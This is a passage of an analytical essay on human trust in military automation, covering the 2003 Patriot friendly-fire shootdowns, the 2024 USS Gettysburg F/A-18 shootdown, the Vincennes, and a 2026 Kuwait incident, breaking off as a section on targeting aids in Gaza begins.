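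Askonas and Howard predicted this, but the testimony comes from people whom drone crews or their publicists chose to quote. Barclay worked for the public affairs office of the wing that flies the drones. Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the survey with instructors and weapons officers among the controllers, but no repeat seems to have appeared. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) called the evidence for a trust gap over drones contested, which is still a reasonable description. At a Hoover Institution event in 2025, Macdonald recalled that she and Schneider had first asked whether people trusted drones, then moved on to why the US military had bought so many of one kind.

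Decisions about buying and keeping drones are a poor substitute for a new survey, because they depend on factors other than trust. Lieutenant General James Slife, as head of Air Force Special Operations Command, doubted that the Reaper could compete with crewed aircraft for a role supporting his troops. According to Niles, in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, his reasons were that it needed a large ground crew and a long runway. In 2026, a writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine urged the Air Force to replace the Reapers it had lost in the Iran war, which is some evidence that they are useful but doesn't show what controllers think of them. In the newest military survey, *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked officers about AI in strategic decisions, not about aircraft overhead.

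Cheap quadcopters have become far more prominent in Ukraine, so the Hoover Institution now considers it outdated to picture drone warfare as expensive aircraft flown from across the globe. Infantry and artillery units there fly many of the quadcopters themselves, so a drone's pilot may well be in as much danger as the soldiers who need the drone's help.

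## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, unlike the Reaper drone, can launch a missile without human approval, so its crew has to judge the computer as well as the target. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. Some other accounts give three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because they include a case in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, although Patriot launched nothing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's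 study of what went wrong.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it by how it flies and whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The computer then displays a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type of object. One symbol stands for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The soldiers compare the symbol with whatever else they know and check whether their rules allow them to fire. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries, and Air Force controllers above it have authority over engagements, but in 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission.

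The next step depends on which of two modes the crew has selected (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where the computer has far more chances to misclassify something. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. According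 to Hawley and colleagues, crews engaged them in automatic mode in both 1991 and 2003. Once a crew had switched it on, they could do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

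Before take-off, ground crew tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure in the IFF equipment, which could happen without warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

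The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had poor information about the surrounding airspace. The board thought better information would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

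When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no answer and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

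The two main accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide: the British board says about a minute, while Hawley, in a 2007 report, says less than ten seconds. The board's figure seems more reliable, because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. With a minute, the crew could have waited briefly to see whether the classification held, rather than having to choose immediately between firing and accepting a possible hit, as they would have with less than ten seconds.

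### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

Pilots were already worried about Patriot missiles. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, wrote in his last email home that avoiding them was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, he and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to the ship from a mission over central Iraq.

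The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported White's aircraft to the battalion command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for them and the troops they were protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

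Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, got further details from unnamed sources. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's own position. The track did not resemble any of the false ones the soldiers had seen before. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone did.

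The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the battalion command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. White saw the missiles, radioed the other pilot and turned, but could not escape them.

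According to Central Command's summary, however, the centre ordered a launch, and the missile track came from White's aircraft. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, the Patriot interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not replay the engagement to check either account.

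If Hawley is right, the soldiers should have been much less reassured by the second battery's report than they were. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Both batteries might therefore have mistaken the same interference for a missile. The soldiers treated the second report as independent confirmation, and nobody seems to have taught them when a second report wasn't independent.

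Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down White's companion. Riggs's sources say that the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol on that battery's screen, and that the battery's officers had orders to launch. The officers had more time because they were farther back, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

### The laboratory's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". He worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". His question led to the laboratory's Patriot Vigilance project. Vane wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable, not to have the two nights reconstructed again. Hawley and his colleagues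 spent most of that summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

The project traced the problem to Patriot's design. Developers had paid little attention to which tasks the automation would leave to operators, or whether people could do them. Parasuraman and Riley call this abuse of automation. Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators did not learn of it from their training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

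Serious warnings cited in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* include a 1996 Pentagon report of very high fratricide levels in tests in the early 1990s, and friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one incident, a Patriot battery would have shot down four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made such warnings easier to ignore. The Army at first said Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced its claim to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. A congressional investigation found good evidence for no more than four. Users' confidence in Patriot after that war therefore rested partly on an inflated record. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have revealed little about how well Patriot could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

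Hawley writes that by 2003 Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training, which consisted of rote drills and gave them little practice in judgement. Soldiers who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat, and the Army's evaluations, which measured the same drills, encouraged that belief. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and the battalion command centre. Hawley concludes that the crews showed automation bias but had done what the Army trained them to do.

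Hawley had a personal stake in this diagnosis, because it supported his own earlier warnings. In 1992 he had written a working paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and he had tried without success to persuade Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious with automatic mode. When he later gave the paper to the Army's investigators, one told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But two other bodies had reached similar conclusions before his team delivered its findings in October 2004. The British board reported that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A Defense Science Board task force (2005), which finished its work in June 2004, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

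### Why the setting mattered

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged nine missiles, with eight clear successes and a ninth that was probably one. But the board's task force identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

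A ratio like that can make even an accurate classifier misleading. If the computer had wrongly classified one sortie in every 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would have been wrong 82% of the time. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce one false alarm, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would almost always be right.

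There seem to have been far more than 41 false tracks. Riggs reports hundreds, most of which did not correspond to any aircraft, so the symbol alone deserved little trust. CBS News adds that the computers usually corrected such mistakes themselves. Since nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, crews and computers together must have filtered out nearly all the false tracks before anyone fired.

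### Crews who already had doubts

The Army taught soldiers to trust the system without question, as the laboratory put it, but not every soldier did. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs repeatedly saw false missile tracks on the screens of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit that later shot down White. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not get Patriot to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

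Other units also had doubts. A soldier in the battery that intercepted the first Iraqi missile told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

White's death is therefore hard to blame on blind trust alone. The battalion knew that its screens sometimes showed missiles that did not exist, and its launchers were on standby because commanders no longer wanted Patriot to fire unchecked. But the soldiers had no reliable way to tell a false track from a real one. They overtrusted this track because it looked more convincing than the false ones they knew and because a second battery had also reported it. The tactical director made a separate mistake by giving an order that let the computer decide whether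 to fire. In Lee and See's terms, he relied on the automation without intending to, so telling him to trust Patriot less would not have helped. He needed a display that made the mode obvious, or an order that could not also act as permission to fire.

### Whether the crews were to blame

The case for crew error is strongest in the F/A-18 shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary gave no details. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley regards the recommendation as clear hindsight bias, and Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

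The battery that held its fire shows that a closer look at the data could prevent a shootdown. But the soldiers who shot down White believed a missile was seconds from landing on them, so they were not necessarily worse at their jobs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules and training, so it can hardly bear most of the blame.

### Accidents built into the system

A second explanation is that the shootdowns were caused by the complexity of the system rather than by the crews. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures that become inevitable when many parts of a system interact in unexpected ways. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns because people are bad at monitoring an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds.

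Ding thinks that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because developers could not easily have foreseen that radars would interfere with each other. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Even the radar interference was less of a surprise by April, because Patriot crews in Jordan and Kuwait had been seeing false tracks since before the invasion, whether or not anyone understood the cause. The theory may explain why Patriot would always have produced some accidents, but the Army had enough warning to make these two less likely.

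### How the Army bought its software

Ding prefers to blame the way the Army and Raytheon developed Patriot. They followed a waterfall process, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design and build the system, and test it with users only near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive and slow. Hawley, who makes the same complaint, told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

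Unlike crew error or complexity, this account explains why developers left known faults in place for years. Hawley also reports that when the Army tested a major software upgrade in 2006, intended partly to correct the problems of 2003, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. However, the soldiers in the test were also poorly trained, so the result could reflect bad software, bad preparation or both.

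Ding also argues that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British board's findings count against this in the Tornado case. A crew that knew about the misclassification problem and had a minute to decide might well have waited. The Army also didn't need new software to warn crews about false tracks, load the Mode 1 codes or tell pilots what Patriot screens were showing. Slow development explains why the faults remained, but not why crews and pilots weren't told about them.

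Institutional overtrust best explains that silence, because an organisation that expects a system to be right has little reason to teach people how it goes wrong. Overtrust also fits the Tornado shootdown closely, since the crew did what their training encouraged. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the design of automatic mode and the ambiguous "ready" order mattered at least as much. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado, and the loss of the F/A-18 had no single cause either.

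### Taking away the authority to fire

By the time White died, some aircrew already saw Patriot as a threat. In late March, an F-16 pilot detected a radar locked on to his aircraft, mistook it for an enemy system and fired a missile that hit a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot who was unapologetic about the attack, because Patriots had regularly been locking on to aircraft and there was now one fewer radar that could do so.

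The soldiers had grown warier too. Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they did not trust the display. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command reported 15 Iraqi missiles in the whole campaign, including nine that Patriot destroyed and six that crews let pass because of where they were going to land.

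Trench Art reports that after the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes. Hawley reports a stricter rule, under which Patriot units could not fire at anything, even in self-defence, without the Air Force's specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so in his view the rule took Patriot out of combat. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion and, luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

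Whether this was undertrust depends on the target. The restriction did little harm in the case of supposed anti-radiation missiles, because armed forces usually launch these from aircraft and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. A symbol showing such a missile was therefore very likely to be false. The British board later found that the rules for self-defence had been too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

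Patriot had, however, stopped all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged. Its two mistakes had killed three people, and the nine missiles would probably have killed more, since the Army credited the first interception alone with protecting a base that held 4,000 soldiers. Patriot had therefore probably saved lives on balance. A rule that kept batteries from firing at ballistic missiles in time showed less trust in Patriot than its record justified.

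The Air Force had some reason for caution, however. A track taken for a ballistic missile had led to White's death, and nobody yet knew why it had appeared. A short ban while investigators looked for the cause was reasonable, especially if few Iraqi missiles remained. The absence of further attacks does not prove that the ban was right, because commanders could not have been sure on 2 April that none would come.

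In principle, they could also have taken the narrower step of letting the battery keep its authority but requiring its crew to approve every shot. The Army later added a control for this called Weapon Safe, Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby and required operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engaged a track. With such a control, the tactical director could have readied his launchers without firing them. The crew would still have had only seconds to work out whether the missile on their screen was real.

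## Air defence errors in the Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

Requiring a person to approve every shot protects friendly aircraft only if that person can tell when to refuse. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the captain of the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* decided to fire at two F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea because he mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The jets came from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which his ship was there to protect. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet just after its crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet. Nobody died. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation almost a year later.

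### How a warship tells friend from enemy

A cruiser's air defence crew works in the combat information center, where screens show the objects the ship is tracking. The Aegis system connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. It tracks more aircraft and missiles than people could by hand, helps the crew identify them and guides the ship's own missiles to a target.

Radar shows where an object is and how it is moving but not whose it is, so the crew also relies on IFF replies and on a radio network called Link 16. Ships and aircraft use Link 16 to share their identities, their positions and what they have detected. If a jet reports its position over Link 16, the ship's computer can label the matching radar track as friendly.

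IFF and Link 16 can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that an object is hostile. An enemy missile sends no reply, and a friendly jet may seem to send none if its equipment or the ship's has broken down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship detects 20 friendly aircraft for every missile. If each system misses 2% of friendly aircraft, independently of the other, an object that neither identifies has a 99% chance of being a missile. If each misses half of them, the chance drops to 17%. The crew would see the same unlabelled track in both cases, so they need to know how well the equipment is working.

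### Weeks of faults

Link 16 and IFF had both been failing on *Gettysburg* for weeks. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had regular outages and that the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had left a series of IFF faults essentially unaddressed. Several of the sailors on duty at *Gettysburg*'s screens described the IFF faults to investigators. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, out-of-date replies stayed on the display, some encrypted replies did not appear, and replies failed to match tracks on a network the ships used to share radar data. The Navy later found the same kind of IFF problem on other ships and began correcting the software.

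These faults were intermittent, which made them harder to allow for than a complete breakdown. A crew knows to disregard a missing reply when its IFF has plainly stopped working, but if the equipment still identifies some aircraft, the crew can easily assume that it would identify the rest.

*Gettysburg* and the carrier's squadrons also had little recent practice together. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had entered the Red Sea on 18 December. One strike-group official told investigators that a joint exercise at sea had lasted two days and left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

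### The night of the shootdown

At about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December, the strike group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the Iran-backed group in Yemen that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had not helped plan the attack. The carrier air wing's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit involved. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.

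The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group spent several hours fending off attacks. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

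The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed in *Gettysburg*'s combat information center as the jets returned, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

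One of the jets was a tanker on its way to land on the carrier. Its crew saw *Gettysburg* launch a missile at about 11:25 p.m. GMT and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the other jet, which had recently refuelled from the tanker, saw the explosion and then a second launch. Their pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

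At 11:25, a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. Only an order within about a minute could have prevented the second launch, so most of the delay came after both missiles had left the ship, when an order mattered mainly for the third jet.

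### What the investigators blamed

The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes their finding as over-reliance by the crew on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", although people at several levels could have prevented it. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain a clear one. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* also reports a finding that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

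The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up or stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention equipment. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, gave equipment more weight. He told Task & Purpose that defects in IFF and in the system for locating friendly aircraft kept the ship from tracking aircraft properly. He also considered the watchstanders inadequately trained.

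Some of the criticism of the captain may be hindsight. The investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but he could not have used information that nobody passed to him. The stronger criticism is that he could have learned more beforehand. IFF had been failing on his own ship for weeks, and the investigators concluded that he could have understood the problem and reduced the risk. Even without knowing that IFF was down at that moment, he could have realised that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. He also knew that commanders had changed the jets' tasks, which was a reason to check that they had all landed.

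Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the investigation, also took some responsibility, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment and training.

It isn't clear whether the Navy punished the captain. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable. The official said this could mean anything from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, but declined to publish the results.

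### Approving a shot without the facts

The Patriot missiles that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 launched automatically when an officer readied the launchers. On *Gettysburg*, the captain consented to firing, so a control that required human consent, such as the one the Army later added to Patriot, would have made no difference.

The error also differs from the usual error of omission, in which someone fails to act because an alert is missing. On *Gettysburg*, a missing friendly label encouraged people to fire, so the equipment could contribute to the mistake without recommending that they do so.

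A person's approval adds protection if it is based on information that did not come from the faulty equipment. Such information was available. The carrier was bringing the jets in to land, and investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. But *Gettysburg*'s crew and the rest of the strike group did not put those facts together in time.

Teaching crews to distrust their sensors in general would be dangerous. A ship under attack from cruise missiles can't wait for proof that each one is hostile, and excessive doubt could kill far more people than were in the two aircrews. The watchstanders needed to know how well IFF and Link 16 were working at that moment. The outgoing watch could have told them, and a warning beside each unlabelled track would have reminded them as they decided whether to fire.

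### Correct data on the Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. This was the worst mistake by an Aegis crew, and better information about the equipment would probably not have prevented it.

According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were under extreme stress. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before.

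Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as harm from a bias against automation, but they don't show that the crew distrusted Aegis. They write only that the crew did not seem to recognise that the aircraft was climbing, and people can misread a display they trust completely. It would be undertrust only if the crew had seen that information and rejected it.

Both crews strongly expected an attack, and the crew of *Gettysburg* also believed that their own jets had landed. *Vincennes* had data that contradicted its crew's expectation, but faulty equipment on *Gettysburg* failed to supply some of the data that would have contradicted what its crew believed.

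In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that software fails if it doesn't meet its users' needs, for example by making critical data hard to find, even if it does what its designers specified. He includes *Vincennes* among the accidents in which the way the military developed a system "set end-users up to fail". On this view, if a trained crew misreads a display in battle, the display is partly to blame. The two explanations are compatible, since the ship's screens could have shown the correct data in a form that was easy to miss under stress.

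### Whether the Navy relies more on people

Kahn and colleagues used the *Vincennes* and 2003 Patriot shootdowns to compare the Navy's approach to automation with the Army's in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They published it in November 2024, a month before *Gettysburg* fired on the F/A-18s. Aegis and Patriot offer very similar choices about how much to leave to the computer.

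| What the computer does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, which people identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies objects | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, which people decide whether to engage | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires at threats unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

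In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy use similar options in Patriot and Aegis very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues therefore describe a "bias towards the system" in the Army and a "bias towards the human" in the Navy.

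The *Gettysburg* case supports their main conclusion, that keeping people in control doesn't prevent every accident. But it weakens their description of the Navy if "bias towards the human" means that sailors are sceptical of information from their equipment. The crew themselves decided to fire, as the Navy prefers, but they relied too much on that information. An organisation can insist that people make the decisions without teaching them to question the information they use.

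The 1991 manual has the same problem. It advised crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not give the correct IFF reply, but if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could heed the warning about IFF and still shoot down a friendly jet by following that instruction. There is no sign that *Gettysburg*'s crew was working from this manual, which was more than 30 years old, but it shows that the Navy's scepticism about IFF had limits even in its written guidance.

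One ship is too little evidence to show how the whole Navy treats automation. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in sustained combat by the time the investigation came out, and *Gettysburg* had spent unusually little time with its strike group. The study's comparison also used few accidents, one of them 36 years old. A better test would compare how often Army and Navy crews accept wrong identifications and reject correct ones in similar exercises.

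### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The *Gettysburg* investigation shows how much can stay hidden after a shootdown. US Central Command (CENTCOM) mentioned the destroyed jet in its first announcement but not the near miss. The Navy did not publish its findings about IFF and Link 16 until almost a year later. Within days of another friendly-fire incident in March 2026, some commentators linked it to automation.

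Three US F-15E fighters taking part in the war against Iran went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and described the cause as under investigation. That phrase could cover missiles launched from the ground or from fighters, but early rumours pointed to a ground-based system such as Patriot.

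The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times, soon reported a different explanation from its sources, who said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. Two days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned that report but said the "general consensus" still blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot. The article linked the incident to a dispute over fully automated weapons. It also acknowledged that it was unclear why Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, and that the cause might be software, human error or both.

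Later evidence made the fighter the more likely cause. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) wrote that a video showed an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and that the damage looked like that from a small heat-seeking missile. He considered the video probably genuine, though nobody had authenticated it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that ground-based systems were no longer the main explanation. Janes, however, called the claim that one F/A-18 had shot down all three jets uncorroborated.

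A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that he had no idea how someone could make such a mistake three times. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the pilot towards the wrong aircraft and that the pilot then saw "what he wanted to see", but he found even that hard to believe. Pilots have misidentified aircraft by sight at close range before. In 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

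If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, Patriot did not cause the shootdown, but automation could still have contributed. A controller might have been working from a false track, or IFF might have failed on either side. No public evidence supports either possibility. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor Kuwait appeared to have published inquiry findings, so the incident can't yet count as an example of overtrust in automation.

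Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft in the same region in 2003, which was a reason to investigate it but not enough to blame it. A more specific account was already public when the article blaming Patriot appeared. Such mistakes can distort the evidence on trust if people keep citing a shootdown as a failure of automation after that explanation has been discredited.

The same caution applies to the F-16 that the US lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. In a preliminary assessment two days later, CENTCOM attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was not yet clear whether anything had hit the F-16, and CENTCOM had not said whether the mistake began with a pilot, a controller or a machine.

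## Targeting decision aids in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crews and the captain of *Gettysburg* thought a missile was about to hit them or the forces they were protecting. Officers who choose targets for air strikes seldom have to decide that quickly, because most of their targets are buildings or people at home. So when they review a target only very briefly, there needs to be a different explanation. Software has helped draw up target lists in Gaza since October 2023 and in Iran since February 2026, and in both wars critics have blamed civilian deaths partly on officers who trusted it too much.

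### What a targeting aid does

A targeting aid is a decision aid that combines intelligence to suggest whom or what to attack. This intelligence may include satellite images, drone video, phone records and lists of sites that analysts identified years earlier. The aid may produce a score for a person, a location for a building, or a plan that matches targets to weapons.

People can review this output at several points. An analyst can check that the person or building is what the software indicates. Someone estimates how many civilians the strike would kill, and a commander approves it. Ideally, somebody also looks again just before the strike in case civilians have arrived. A person is in the loop throughout, because the software doesn't release the weapon. But the later checks often depend on the first one. An officer who estimates the civilian deaths around a suspected militant's home usually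 assumes that the man is a militant.

### Lavender

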